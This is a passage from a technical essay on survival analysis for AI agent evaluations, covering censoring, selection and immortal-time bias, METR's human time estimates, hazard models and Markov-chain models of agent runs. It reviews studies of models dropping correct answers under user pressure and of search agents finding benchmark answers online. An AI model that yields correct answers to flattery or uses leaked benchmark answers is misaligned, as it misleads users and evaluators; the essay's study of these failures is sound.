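| 20 minutes | 78% | 11.4 minutes | 15.5 minutes | 20 minutes |
| 60 minutes | 39% | 13.8 minutes | 23.6 minutes | 60 minutes |
| 120 minutes | 22% | 14.4 minutes | 26.5 minutes | 120 minutes |

The slowest agent takes six times as long as the fastest, but its successes take only three minutes longer on average. However slow an agent is, this average can't go above 15 minutes, half the limit. The average also depends heavily on the limit. If the evaluator allowed two hours instead of 30 minutes, the 60-minute agent's successes would average 41 minutes, and the agent would seem three times slower.

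The last column recovers the true mean because it includes the time spent on runs that didn't succeed. In 100 runs of the 60-minute agent, the successes take about 541 minutes in total and the timeouts take 1,820. Dividing the sum by 39.3 successes gives 60 minutes. This works only if the hazard is constant. If half of the runs could never succeed and the rest had a mean of 60 minutes, the result would be 136 minutes. That is still the time the evaluator spends per success with a 30-minute limit, but it isn't the average time to success of any group of runs.

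A better agent can have a longer average time on the tasks it solves. Suppose agent A solves 40 tasks in 10 minutes each. Agent B solves the same 40 in 8 minutes each, and another 20 in 50 minutes each. B is faster on every task A can solve, but it averages 22 minutes per solved task, compared with A's 10. Comparing only the tasks both solve would avoid this mistake, but it would ignore the 20 that only B solves.

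Costs have the same problem. In Kumar and colleagues' data, solved tasks cost $0.085 on average and failed ones $0.312. Counting the failures, the cost per success was $0.16, so someone who budgets $0.085 per solved task will run out of money about halfway to their target number of successes.

### Dropping or repeating selected runs

Deleting crashed runs favours whichever outcome comes sooner, as in the earlier outage examples, and the size of the bias depends on how common crashes are. The agent that Kumar and colleagues tested solved 80.3% of its tasks, in a median of 10 steps, while its failures took a median of 23. Suppose every success takes exactly 10 steps, every failure takes exactly 23, and each step carries a 1% risk of an unrelated crash. Then 90% of the would-be successes finish, compared with 79% of the would-be failures, and deleting the crashed runs raises the success rate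 to 82.3%. With a 5% risk per step, it rises to 89%.

Many evaluators rerun a crashed run from the beginning. If they repeat it until an attempt finishes, the expected success rate is the same 82.3% as when they delete crashed runs, because an attempt that would have failed after 23 steps is more likely to crash and be replaced. Repeating is harmless only if the decision to repeat doesn't depend on how the run was going. Here it does, because longer runs are more likely to crash. An evaluator can avoid the bias by resuming the run from a saved state, repeating the whole batch including the finished runs, or treating the crash as censoring.

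Selection bias matters little when crashes are very rare. Two of the 71 failures in *CURA* had outside causes. The model provider's content filter stopped one run, and the benchmark's grading program crashed on the other. Kumar and colleagues count both as failures. If both had passed, the success rate would be 80.9%, so one sentence giving the range is enough.

Rerunning only the failed runs causes a different bias. Kumar and colleagues reran 70 of the failures with a stronger model as the planner, and 23 succeeded. Adding these to the original successes gives 313 of 361 tasks, or 86.7%. But this procedure requires knowing which runs failed, and it can't turn a success into a failure. When the monitor's alarm was used to choose which runs got help from the stronger model, 23 failures again became successes, but the alarm also selected 46 of the original successes, and 8 of these failed when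 rerun. The total was 305 tasks, or 84.5%.

Even the 23 rescued failures don't measure the benefit of the stronger model, because the original agent might have solved some of those tasks on a second attempt. To find out how many, the evaluator would have to rerun the same failures with the original agent.

### Failure rates among the runs still going

An accurate conditional rate can still give the wrong impression. Suppose an agent attempts 2,000 tasks, and the event is failure. The risk of failure at every step is 2% on 1,000 safe tasks and 20% on 1,000 risky ones. No run ends in any other way during the period of interest.

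| Step | Safe tasks still going | Risky tasks still going | Share of these runs that fail at this step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 11.0% |
| 6 | 904 | 328 | 6.8% |
| 11 | 817 | 107 | 4.1% |
| 21 | 668 | 12 | 2.3% |

No task gets safer, but the pooled failure rate falls from 11% at step 1 to about 4% at step 11 because the risky tasks fail early and leave the pool. An evaluator who saw only the last column might wrongly conclude that the agent becomes more reliable as a run goes on, and that help in the first few steps would make the rest of the run safer.

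The 4.1% is still useful as a forecast. If someone picks one of the runs that have lasted ten steps and knows nothing about its task, the chance that it fails at the next step is 4.1%. Multiplying the pooled step survival rates also gives the correct survival curve for the whole set of tasks, but the pooled rates don't describe what happens over time on any one task.

Among runs that reach step n, the success rate at that step can fall as n grows because the easy tasks are solved first, just as it can fall from one attempt to the next. This can happen even if the agent is as effective at step 50 as at step 1.

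If failure is the only way a run can end and each task has a constant risk of failure per step, the pooled failure rate cannot rise, so a rise would show that at least some tasks get riskier. But most agents can also end a run by succeeding, so the pooled rate can rise without any task becoming riskier. Suppose half of the tasks are easy, with a 10% chance of success and a 1% chance of failure at each step, and the other half are hard, with a 1% chance of success and a 5% chance of failure. The pooled failure rate rises from 3.0% at step 1 to 4.0% at step 21 because the easy tasks leave the pool faster, mostly through success.

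Graphs of an agent's behaviour over time can mislead for the same reason. Kumar and colleagues plot the median of a risk score at each step, separately for failed and successful runs, and note that each median covers only the runs still active. The median may change between steps 10 and 30 because short runs have ended, rather than because scores changed within the runs that continue. An analyst can check this by following one fixed group, such as the runs that lasted at least 30 steps, over the first 30 steps. This group is also selected, but its membership stays the same.

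### Why long runs fail more often

Evaluators often notice that long runs fail more often than short ones. In *CURA*, failed runs were on average 2.4 times as long as successful ones. When the agent announced success within its first ten steps, it was right 88% of the time, compared with only 41% when it did so after more than fifty steps.

Long runs may cause agents to fail, for example by making them lose track of earlier steps, but these figures can't show this because task difficulty affects both length and success. In the example with easy and hard tasks, 61% of the runs that end within ten steps succeed, compared with 29% of those that last more than 30. Yet on any single task in that example, a run's length is unrelated to its outcome, because the chances of success and failure are constant at each step. A run on an easy task that ends at step 40 is just as likely to have succeeded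 as one that ends at step 4.

A run's outcome can also affect its length. An agent that has solved the task can stop, but one that is stuck may keep trying. Kumar and colleagues found three failed runs in which the agent reopened the same spreadsheet wizard about every 15 steps until it reached the 100-step limit. The agent was failing before those runs became long.

The step limit adds to the association, because runs that reach it usually count as failures. This was a minor factor for the main agent in *CURA*, since only 6 of its 71 failures reached the limit. It mattered much more for a weaker agent that Kumar and colleagues tested on the same tasks. That agent reached the limit in 147 runs and passed only 15 of them.

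An analyst should therefore be careful about using run length to decide what to change. Stopping every run at 50 steps would cut off the runs that fail most often, but it wouldn't make any of them succeed. Kumar and colleagues calculated that stopping runs when their monitor raised an alarm would have saved 27% of the steps but lowered the success rate from 80.3% to 72.3%. The alarm threshold they used falsely flagged 10% of successful runs. To learn whether length itself causes failures, the analyst has to compare repeated runs of the same task. Excluding tasks that the agent always or never solves from this comparison can introduce another selection bias.

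### Immortal time bias

The bias becomes more severe when an analyst sorts runs by something that can happen only if the run lasts long enough. For example, a medical study might compare patients who received an organ transplant with patients on the same waiting list who did not. Patients who die in the first month are unlikely to have received an organ, so most of them are counted in the group without a transplant. The transplant patients would seem to live longer even if the operation did nothing. Epidemiologists call this immortal time bias, because patients in the transplant group could not have died during their wait.

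Suppose an agent has a 5% risk of failure at every step, and the harness makes it review its work after step 20 if it is still running. The review has no effect. About 36% of runs last long enough to get a review, and these fail at step 40 on average, compared with about step 9 for the rest. An analyst who compares the two groups will conclude that reviews make runs more than four times as long, but the difference arises only because a run must survive 20 steps to be reviewed.

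One remedy is to count the steps before the review as time without a review. Out of 1,000 runs, 642 fail during about 12,830 steps without a review, and 358 fail during about 7,170 steps after one. Both failure rates are 5% per step, so the apparent benefit disappears. Another remedy, landmark analysis, is to choose a step in advance, keep only the runs that reached it, group them by what has already happened, and compare what happens afterwards. It suits behaviours that some runs show by the chosen step and others don't.

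When the event is success, the bias makes late behaviours look harmful instead of helpful. An agent that succeeds at step 5 has had little chance to revise its plan, ask for help or complain that it is stuck. Kumar and colleagues searched the agent's written reasoning for phrases such as "going in circles" and found at least one in 83% of failed runs and 45% of successful ones. Failed runs averaged 25.6 such phrases and successful ones 3.5, a sevenfold difference. Length accounts for part of this gap, as Kumar and colleagues point out. Failed runs were 2.4 times as long, so the difference per step is only about threefold. The phrases could still be a useful warning sign, but the remaining difference doesn't show that they contribute to failure, because agents probably write them more often on hard tasks.

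### How long a task takes a person

Selection bias also enters METR's time horizon, a well-known measure of AI progress, through its estimates of how long tasks take humans. To get these estimates, METR paid skilled professionals to attempt the tasks and timed their attempts. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) estimated each task's length as the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times. This is an average calculated on logarithms, which gives less weight to a few very long times. For HCAST, the largest of their three task sets, they kept 286 successful attempts out of about 460 attempts in total. They excluded failures, attempts with problems such as the use of forbidden AI tools, and attempts at tasks outside their selection.

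*Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor* reports that people could give up on a task and that METR mostly stopped them at about eight hours. It gives a hypothetical example in which one task takes people anywhere from 1 to 10 hours and another takes anywhere from 1 to 100 hours, with all times in each range equally likely. If METR stops everyone at eight hours, the successful times for both tasks are spread evenly between one and eight hours, so both get a length of about 4 hours. The geometric mean of everybody's full times would be 4.8 hours for the first task and 39 hours for the second. The tasks differ in the share of people who finish before the cutoff, 78% for the first and 7% for the second, but averaging only the successful times discards that information.

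A more realistic assumption gives a similar result. Kwa and colleagues report that human times are roughly log-normal (their logarithms follow a bell curve). Suppose one standard deviation is a factor of 2.3 in either direction, everyone works for up to eight hours, and nobody gives up.

| True median time | People who finish within 8 hours | Geometric mean of the successful times |
|---|---|---|
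| 2 hours | 95% | 1.8 hours |
| 4 hours | 80% | 3.0 hours |
| 8 hours | 50% | 4.1 hours |
| 16 hours | 20% | 5.0 hours |
| 32 hours | 5% | 5.7 hours |

The bias is small for short tasks and very large for long ones. An agent that could do half of all 16-hour tasks would appear to do only half of all 5-hour tasks. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that counting only successes makes tasks look too short and so underestimates the models' abilities. They expect this to matter most for long tasks, where often fewer than half of the people succeeded.

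METR avoids the problem for one task set, RE-Bench, which consists of machine-learning research problems. Everyone has eight hours to get the best result they can, so each task's length is eight hours by definition. An agent has to reach the average human score.

### Failed attempts as censored times

In a hypothetical example, six people attempt a task. Three succeed, after 3, 5 and 6 hours, one gives up after 4 hours, and METR stops the other two at 8 hours. The geometric mean of the successful times is 4.5 hours. If the three failed attempts are treated as censored, the Kaplan–Meier estimate of the median is 6 hours. For log-normal times, the geometric mean equals the median, so the two results are directly comparable.

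In a later note on the limits of the measure, METR agrees that survival analysis would increase the estimated task lengths. METR left out failed attempts because people "often failed for non-relevant reasons". Kwa and colleagues mention lack of expertise, interruptions and boredom. The pay scheme also encouraged people to guess quickly or give up early if they expected to earn more on another task. Kwa and colleagues also thought it impractical to collect enough attempts to estimate a full curve of success against time for each task.

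But an attempt that stopped for an irrelevant reason is usually better censored than deleted. If a contractor stops after three hours because of a family emergency, we know the task would have taken them more than three hours. The emergency gives no further information about how long it would have taken, so the censoring is independent. Deleting the attempt discards the three hours and, as with crashed runs, biases the remaining times towards short ones.

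The eight-hour limit is an even clearer case. METR set it in advance, and somebody still working at that point needs more than eight hours. Boredom and the pay scheme are harder to deal with. A contractor who leaves for a better-paid task has probably noticed that this one is going slowly, so those who give up would have taken longer than those who continue. Censoring their attempts would then still make the task look too short, but it would be less wrong than deleting them, because deletion ignores even the hours they had already worked.

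METR's reason is convincing for people who lacked the expertise. The aim is to measure how long a task takes a qualified person, and someone who doesn't know the field might never finish. Treating that attempt as censored would make the task look longer than it is for an expert. It would be better to exclude such people by their background, before seeing their results, because a failed attempt doesn't prove that someone was unqualified. METR recorded the contractors' screens and audio, so it may also be possible to classify why each failed attempt ended.

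Censoring a failed attempt instead of deleting it changes the Kaplan–Meier estimate mainly when the attempt was long. If somebody submits a wrong answer after ten minutes and nobody has succeeded by then, the estimate is the same either way.

There are also too few attempts to estimate a separate curve for each task. Kwa and colleagues had fewer than four successes per task on average among the HCAST tasks with human times, and a Kaplan–Meier curve for a hard task might never reach 50%. An analyst would probably have to assume that human times are log-normal with a similar spread on every task. The resulting task lengths would depend on that assumption, particularly for tasks where most people failed.

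### How much the human times matter

ErnestScribbler (2026) estimates in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* that accounting for failed human attempts raises the models' time horizons by 28–47%. This bias is considerable but smaller than the uncertainty about any one recent model. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 was 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. An increase of 28–47% would bring the estimate to about 6–7 hours, well inside that interval. Adding tasks would narrow the interval but not remove the bias.

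The trend over time is much less sensitive. Kwa and colleagues found that horizons have doubled roughly every seven months since 2019, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation that ErnestScribbler tried. This makes sense if the correction multiplies all models' horizons by a similar factor, which leaves the doubling time unchanged. A bias that grows with task length could still make progress look slower than it is. ErnestScribbler also suggests that METR may have given harder tasks to stronger people, though this can't be tested with the available data. Hard tasks would then look shorter than they are for a typical contractor.

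*Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* makes the same criticism of timing only the people who succeed, and proposes comparing models with the human success rate at each task length. By this standard, GPT-5 was more reliable than the contractors on tasks of up to about 4.5 hours, though its 50% time horizon was only 2.3 hours. But the proposal uses METR's task lengths without correcting them. It also counts every failed attempt against the humans, including those that ended because of boredom or an interruption, which makes people look less capable than they are. Kwa and colleagues calculated the contractors' time horizon in this way and got only about 1.5 hours, which they regard as artificially low.

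METR had not changed its basic method as of May 2026. Its results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, still describes taking the geometric mean of successful human times, and using expert estimates or times from quality-assurance tests where reliable human times are missing. Some details may have changed since May, because *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's capability update of November 2026, includes an appendix on estimating difficulty and timing humans.

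METR also believes that its times are too *long* in another respect, because the contractors know less about a task than someone who does similar work every day. On five problems from METR's own software, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as its maintainers. No treatment of failed attempts can settle which of these times to use, because that depends on the choice of estimand. An evaluator has to decide whether "a two-hour task" means two hours for a newcomer or for someone who already knows the code.

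For the longest tasks, the main problem is that METR has few human times. METR (2026) reports that it had measured them for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more in its enlarged task set, Time Horizon 1.1. The other lengths are estimates, which could be too high or too low. In *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor*, the contributor says that METR's data list the easy version of their task at 18 hours and the hard version at 10. These figures came mainly from the hours a tester reported, and both the tester and the contributor earned more if the tester reported more hours. Leaving out all tasks with estimated lengths barely changed the trend in the original data, possibly because no model could solve most of them at the time. Models can now do much longer tasks, so errors in these estimates matter more. Failed attempts would be particularly useful here,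 because if a qualified person works on a task for eight hours without finishing it, we know that person needs more than eight hours, even if nobody has completed the task.

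## Modelling the risk of failure step by step

A survival curve describes one group of runs. An evaluator who wants to compare eight models under 64 sets of instructions would need 512 curves, many based on only a few events. A hazard model uses all the runs at once to estimate how much each factor raises or lowers the risk at every step. The event here is a failure unless otherwise noted.

### One row per run and step

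The simplest hazard model for agents is an ordinary logistic regression. The analyst makes a table with one row for each step a run takes, up to and including its first failure, and records whether the run failed at that step. Suppose run A has a checking tool and fails at step 3. It adds three rows, with a failure recorded only in the third. Run B has no such tool, and the evaluator stops it after step 2, before it has failed, so it adds two rows with no failure recorded.

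| Run | Step | Has the tool | Failed at this step |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| A | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| A | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 2 | 0 | 0 |

Run B has no row for step 3 because nobody knows what would have happened there, and censoring needs no other treatment. If $h(t)$ is a run's hazard at step $t$, the probability of run A's record is $[1-h(1)][1-h(2)]\,h(3)$ and that of run B's is $[1-h(1)][1-h(2)]$. Logistic regression multiplies exactly these terms when it treats the five rows as five yes-or-no outcomes. The model is

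$$\log\frac{h_i(t)}{1-h_i(t)}=\alpha_t+\beta\,x_i(t),$$

where $x_i(t)$ is 1 if run $i$ has the tool. Each step has its own $\alpha_t$, so the risk can rise and fall freely over time. Without $x$, the fitted hazard at each step is the share of runs at risk that fail there, and the model reproduces the Kaplan–Meier curve.

The odds ratio is $e^\beta$, so if $\beta$ is 0.69, the tool doubles the odds of failing at any step. At a step where runs without the tool have a 5% risk, their odds are 5 to 95. Doubling them to 10 to 95 gives a risk of 9.5%. If all 20 steps of a task carry these risks, 64% of runs fail without the tool and 86% with it, so doubling the odds at each step doesn't double the number of failures.

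The variable $x$ can also change during a run, for example from 0 to 1 when the agent reviews its work. Letting it change avoids immortal time bias. Each row must use only information from before that step's outcome.

If a run can also end in success, its rows stop at that step too. The coefficients then describe the risk of failure among runs still in progress. To calculate what share of runs will eventually fail, the analyst also needs a second model for the hazard of success.

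### Models that multiply the hazard or the time

Medical studies usually use the Cox proportional hazards model, $h_i(t)=h_0(t)\,e^{\beta x_i}$, which leaves the baseline hazard $h_0(t)$ unspecified. Whenever a run fails, the model gives each run $j$ still at risk a probability proportional to $e^{\beta x_j}$ of being the one that fails. The baseline cancels out of these probabilities, and the estimate of $\beta$ is the value that makes the observed sequence of failures most likely. The model assumes that the hazard ratio, $e^\beta$, stays the same throughout the run. The logistic model makes the same assumption about the odds ratio, and the two ratios nearly agree when the risk at each step is small. A Cox model needs a correction for ties when many runs fail at the same step, so the logistic model is more convenient for runs of 8 or 20 steps.

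An accelerated failure time (AFT) model describes the time itself:

$$\log T_i=\mu+\beta x_i+\sigma\varepsilon_i.$$

Here $e^\beta$ is a time ratio. If it is 0.5 and half of the runs without the tool fail by step 20, half of those with the tool fail by step 10. The analyst must choose a distribution for the random term $\varepsilon$. Because of this choice, AFT models are more efficient than Cox models when the distribution is right and more sensitive to error when it is wrong, according to *Long-Term Mortality Following STN-DBS in Parkinson's Disease* (2026), a study of patients after brain surgery. The usual choices (Weibull, log-normal and log-logistic) also imply that every run would fail eventually, which is doubtful for an agent that can do the task reliably.

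Unrecorded differences between tasks distort hazard ratios. In the earlier example, half the tasks are safe and half are risky, and an agent has a 2% risk of failure at each step of a safe task and 20% at each step of a risky one. If a second agent has exactly twice the risk on every task, the pooled hazards at step 1 are 11% and 22%, a ratio of 2. By step 11, they are 4.1% and 4.3%, a ratio of only 1.06, because the second agent has already failed nearly all its risky tasks. A Cox model that ignores the task would return an average of these ratios that depends on how long the evaluator let the runs continue.

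*Built-in Selection Bias in Proportional Hazards Models with Omitted Covariates* (2026) recommends AFT models as an alternative for this reason. Leaving out a variable unrelated to $x$ does not change the average effect of $x$ on $\log T$, but it does change the distribution of $T$. An analyst with heavily censored data can therefore still get the wrong answer by assuming the wrong shape for that distribution.

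### Waiting for a second marshmallow

The largest application to agents is *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents*, in which Bogdanov and colleagues gave agents a version of the marshmallow test. At each of 20 steps, an agent can take one marshmallow, which ends the run, or wait. If it waits to the end, it gets two. The event is taking the single marshmallow.

The study covers 84,540 runs across eight models, including GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3 Haiku and Llama 3.1 8B. The prompts varied the agent's age (child, adult, senior or unstated), its appetite for sweets (four levels), whether it could see what other agents did, and whether it had to question itself before deciding. The agent took the early reward in 17.6% of runs, and did so at the first opportunity in 6.2%.

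| Comparison | Odds ratio, eight models | Odds ratio, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|
| Child rather than adult | 8.65 | 66.3 |
| Senior rather than adult | 5.60 | 7.55 |
| Neutral about sweets rather than craving them | 0.26 | 0.03 |
| Compulsory rather than optional self-questioning | 1.10 | 1.42 |
| Unable rather than able to see other agents | 0.99 | 0.78 |

The last column comes from *Delay-of-Gratification as a Multi-Agent Survival Micro-benchmark for Long-Horizon LLMs*, the same team's study of 19,200 runs with a single model. An odds ratio of 8.65 raises a 1% risk at a given step to 8%. Compulsory self-questioning made agents slightly more likely to give in. Being unable to see other agents lowered the odds of giving in by 22% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite (95% interval 17% to 27%) but made no detectable difference across the eight models, so a pooled odds ratio can misrepresent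 the effect on an individual model.

The eight-model regression includes a term for the model family, but the published specification has only one set of step effects $\alpha_t$ for all eight models. This allows one model to have higher odds than another but forces their odds to rise and fall at the same steps. But the observed hazards are nearly flat for GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3 Haiku and high at the start for Gemini and DeepSeek, while those for Llama 3.1 8B and Devstral peak at the start and again in the last few minutes. Separate step effects for each model would be better, and there is enough data to estimate them.

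Bogdanov and colleagues also report a median time of 17 steps to taking the reward. This cannot be the median of the survival curve, which never falls to 50% because 82% of runs never took the reward. It also cannot be the median among the runs that took the reward, which is how the text describes it. More than a third of those runs took it at the first opportunity. The restricted mean is 16.47 steps, and runs that lasted through step 19 account for about 15.7 of those steps, so the others must have lasted between 4 and 5 steps on average. If half of them had lasted 17 steps or more, their average would be at least 8.5.

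The figure is almost certainly an average of medians. The study has 512 cells, one for each combination of model and condition. It gives a "median" of 16.97 for agents that could see others and 16.99 for those that could not, labels both as means across cells, and reports 16.98 overall. The median was probably the last step in cells where most agents waited, and near zero in cells where most gave in immediately. The 17.6% also seems to be an average over cells, because the 14,025 early rewards are 16.6% of all runs. The correct summary is that the median was not reached. The same correction applies to the study of Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, which gives a median of 14.8 steps although agents never took the reward in 75.9% of runs.

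Whether these events are failures is also debatable. An agent that is told it is a child who craves sweets, and then eats the marshmallow, may just be playing its role well.

### Talking a model out of a correct answer

Li, Krishnan and Padman (2025), in *Time-to-Inconsistency*, studied how long models stick to a correct answer under pressure. They tested nine models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1, on 700 questions from 39 subjects. After the model gives a correct first answer, the user sends up to eight messages such as "Are you sure?" or a claim to be an expert who knows the answer is wrong. The event is the first turn at which the model abandons its correct answer, and conversations in which the model stays correct through all eight turns are censored. The data contain 36,951 turns.

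Their main explanatory variables measure drift, the distance in meaning between messages, calculated with a language-embedding model. A large jump from one user message to the next was associated with a much higher risk of failure. For GPT-4o, the hazard ratio was about 4.7 and the time ratio about 0.15. Greater total drift since the start was associated with a lower risk, with time ratios between 1.4 and 2.6 in the AFT models. Li and colleagues conclude that abrupt changes are catastrophic while gradual ones help models adapt.

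Both conclusions are doubtful. The user's messages come from eight templates, so the size of a jump depends largely on which template follows which. The regressions do not include the template as a variable, so the apparent effect of a jump may be the effect of a particularly persuasive message.

The protective effect of total drift could be immortal time bias. The Cox model uses the drift up to each turn, but the AFT models use a summary of the whole conversation. If that summary stops when the model gives in, longer conversations will have more total drift because they contain more messages. If it continues to the eighth message, it includes messages sent after the model gives in. The AFT result therefore can't confirm the Cox result, although Li and colleagues present it as confirmation.

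They measured predictive accuracy on held-out conversations in two ways. The concordance index is the share of comparable pairs in which the conversation with the higher predicted risk fails first, so random guessing gives 0.5. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability that a conversation lasts beyond a given turn and the outcome (1 if it does, 0 if it doesn't), so lower is better.

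| Model | Concordance | Brier score, average over turns |
|---|---|---|
| Cox | 0.861 | 0.344 |
| Cox with separate drift effects for each language model | 0.868 | 0.343 |
| Weibull AFT | 0.874 | 0.180 |
| Weibull AFT with separate drift effects | 0.869 | 0.175 |
| Random survival forest (an average of many decision trees) | 0.845 | 0.190 |

The differences in concordance are small, but the AFT models have much better reported Brier scores than the Cox models. Li and colleagues attribute this partly to the Cox assumption of constant hazard ratios, which their tests reject for message-to-message drift (p = 0.03). But there is probably an error in the Cox predictions or in the scoring, because both Cox models score worse than 0.25, the score from predicting 50% for every conversation at every turn. A model that ranks conversations well should not do worse than that.

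The scores at turn 8 suggest the same thing. The log-normal AFT model scores 0.000 there, which would require near-certain, correct predictions for every conversation. Of the 140 test conversations in the paper's breakdown, 88 had failed by then and 52 had not. The code may have counted conversations that reached turn 8 as having failed there, in which case a model would get a perfect score by predicting that every conversation fails by then. Until someone checks this, the Brier scores are weak evidence for choosing AFT over Cox.

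A concordance of 0.87 may also come mainly from separating hard questions from easy ones, or language models that rarely change their answers from those that often do, rather than from detecting when a particular conversation is about to go wrong. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites work on predicting agent failures in which almost all the pairs used to calculate the published accuracy consisted of runs at different tasks. Among runs at the same task, predictions made early in the run were close to chance.

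Li and colleagues also used an AFT model as an alarm for upcoming failures. If a conversation has survived to turn $t$, its chance of failing within the next two turns is $1-S(t+2)/S(t)$, and the alarm goes off when this exceeds a threshold. It went off before the failure in 76% of failing conversations, a median of two turns ahead, and in 19% of the others. With a simple threshold on drift, the corresponding rates were 62% and 32%. The test was retrospective, so it doesn't show whether a warning would have helped anyone prevent a failure.

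The marshmallow experiments and the study of abandoned answers measure consistency of behaviour, not whether a model can complete useful tasks. An agent can wait 20 steps for a marshmallow and still be unable to fix a bug. The study's conversations all start from correct answers, so a model that knows very little could still get an excellent survival curve by defending the few easy answers it gets right.

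*Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applies a Cox model to something closer to capability. Agents search the web to answer medical exam questions, and the event is reaching the correct answer. The explanatory variables switch from 0 to 1 when an agent comes across the benchmark's question or its answer online. The timing of the switch matters because longer searches have more chances to find a leak. The hazard ratio estimates how much a leak speeds up a correct answer. On MedMCQA, one of six benchmarks, the agent Tongyi Deep Research was right on 97.5% of the questions for which it had retrieved the answer, and on 84.4% of those where its searches had turned up only suspicious web addresses.

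### Why the state of a run matters

The step number often stands in for something else, such as whether the agent has already made a mistake. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites results for GPT-4 in the coding harness SWE-agent, where 90.5% of edits eventually succeeded, but only 57.2% did after a failed edit. Hard tasks probably account for part of this difference.

The same paper illustrates this with a model in which a run is clean, contaminated by an error, or failed. At each step, a clean run picks up an error with probability 0.03 and a contaminated run fails with probability 0.05. If the agent never corrects its errors, about 10% of runs survive 100 steps. If it corrects them with probability 0.25 per step, about 60% do. Without correction, the hazard among surviving runs climbs from zero at the first step towards 3%, even though the transition probabilities stay constant. A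 regression on step number alone would show the rising risk but not its cause.

This is an absorbing Markov chain. A run moves between states with probabilities that depend only on its current state, and once it enters an absorbing state, it never leaves. Engineers have long used such chains to study software reliability. In *Measuring the Unmeasurable*, Tran-Truong and Le (2026) apply them to agents, with success and failure as the absorbing states.

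Their program, TraceToChain, converts each step of a log into numbers that describe, for example, the type of tool and any error code. It groups similar steps into states and counts the moves between them. The estimated probability of a move from state $i$ to state $j$ is

$$\hat Q_{ij}=\frac{c_{ij}+1}{c_i+m+2},$$

where $c_{ij}$ counts those moves, $c_i$ counts all moves out of state $i$, and $m$ is the number of working states. The added 1 keeps rare moves from getting a probability of zero. A run stopped by its budget contributes the moves it made before then.

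### A worked example with three working states

Suppose a coding agent is always planning, editing or debugging, and each row of the table gives the probabilities of its next move.

| From | Planning | Editing | Debugging | Success | Failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Editing | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Debugging | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 |

Let $Q$ be the three-by-three block of moves between working states, $r$ the column of success probabilities, and $e$ a vector that marks planning as the starting state. The chance of success within $d$ steps is

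$$R(d)=e^{\top}\left(I+Q+\dots+Q^{d-1}\right)r,\qquad R_\infty=e^{\top}(I-Q)^{-1}r.$$

Each power of $Q$ gives the chances of being in each working state after the corresponding number of steps, and multiplying by $r$ gives the chance that the next step is a success. Here $R(5)$ is 47.5%, $R(10)$ is 62.9% and $R_\infty$ is 66.7%.

The matrix $(I-Q)^{-1}$ gives the expected number of visits to each state. On average, a run visits planning 2.33 times, editing 1.67 times and debugging 0.83 times, so it lasts 4.83 steps. Runs can succeed only from editing, with a 40% chance on each visit, so 1.67 expected visits give the 66.7% probability of success. Runs that succeed take 4.67 steps on average.

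Evaluators can also use the chain to estimate the effects of hypothetical changes. If better error messages cut the risk of failure while debugging from 0.2 to 0.1 and raised the chance of returning to editing to 0.7, $R_\infty$ would rise to 72.7%. This assumes nothing else about the agent's behaviour would change. Tran-Truong and Le sensibly treat such calculations as a way to decide which changes are worth a new benchmark run.

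For independent runs, using $R_\infty$ as the success probability in the usual formulas gives pass@k and pass^k. In the example, with an unlimited budget, pass@3 is 96% and pass^3 is 30%. With a limit of five steps, $R(5)$ has to replace $R_\infty$, and the values drop to 86% and 11%.

The formulas also fail if tasks differ in difficulty. Suppose the agent always solves half of the tasks and solves each of the others a third of the time. The average success rate is still 66.7%, but pass@3 is 85% and pass^3 is 52%. Tran-Truong and Le prove that such differences never raise pass@k or lower pass^k, and suggest using the gap between observed pass^k and $R_\infty^k$ as a warning sign. An evaluator with several runs per task can calculate both measures without the chain.

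### Does the chain fit?

The central assumption is that the current state contains everything relevant about the past. In the example, an agent debugging for the tenth time has the same prospects as one debugging for the first time, which seems wrong for an agent stuck in a loop.

TraceToChain tests the fit in two ways and accepts a chain only if it passes both. A Kolmogorov–Smirnov test compares the predicted and observed times of success among successful runs. The second test checks whether the last two states predict the next move better than the last one alone, using the Akaike information criterion, which rewards a close fit and penalises extra parameters. In simulations, the program accepted all 30 datasets that came from a true chain and rejected all 15 in which the next move depended on the last two states. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test alone would have accepted those 15 as well, so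 a good match to the times of success is little evidence that the chain is right.

Tran-Truong and Le then simulated 400 runs for each of seven agent frameworks, fitted a chain to half of each set and compared it with the other half. The predicted success curve was never more than 5.3 percentage points from the observed one, and the smallest Kolmogorov–Smirnov p-value was 0.78. Gaps of this size are about what chance would produce with 200 runs in each half. However, the simulated runs came from absorbing Markov chains, so the results show that the program can recover a chain when there is one, but not whether real agents behave like one. Tran-Truong and Le acknowledge this and name SWE-bench and τ-bench as future tests.

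The assumption matters most beyond the longest budget tried, where there are no successes to count. The chain's forecast there depends on late steps behaving like early ones, and the 1 added to each transition count can have a large effect. With three working states, a state that the agent left 45 times without succeeding still gets a 2% chance of success per visit. Over hundreds of further steps, the model could predict frequent success for an agent that has never solved the task.

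## Predicting how long an agent will need from runs that were stopped early

Someone about to give an agent a task may want to know how many steps to allow so that it succeeds, say, 90% of the time. The evaluator has a log of past runs, but many hit a limit before the agent succeeded.

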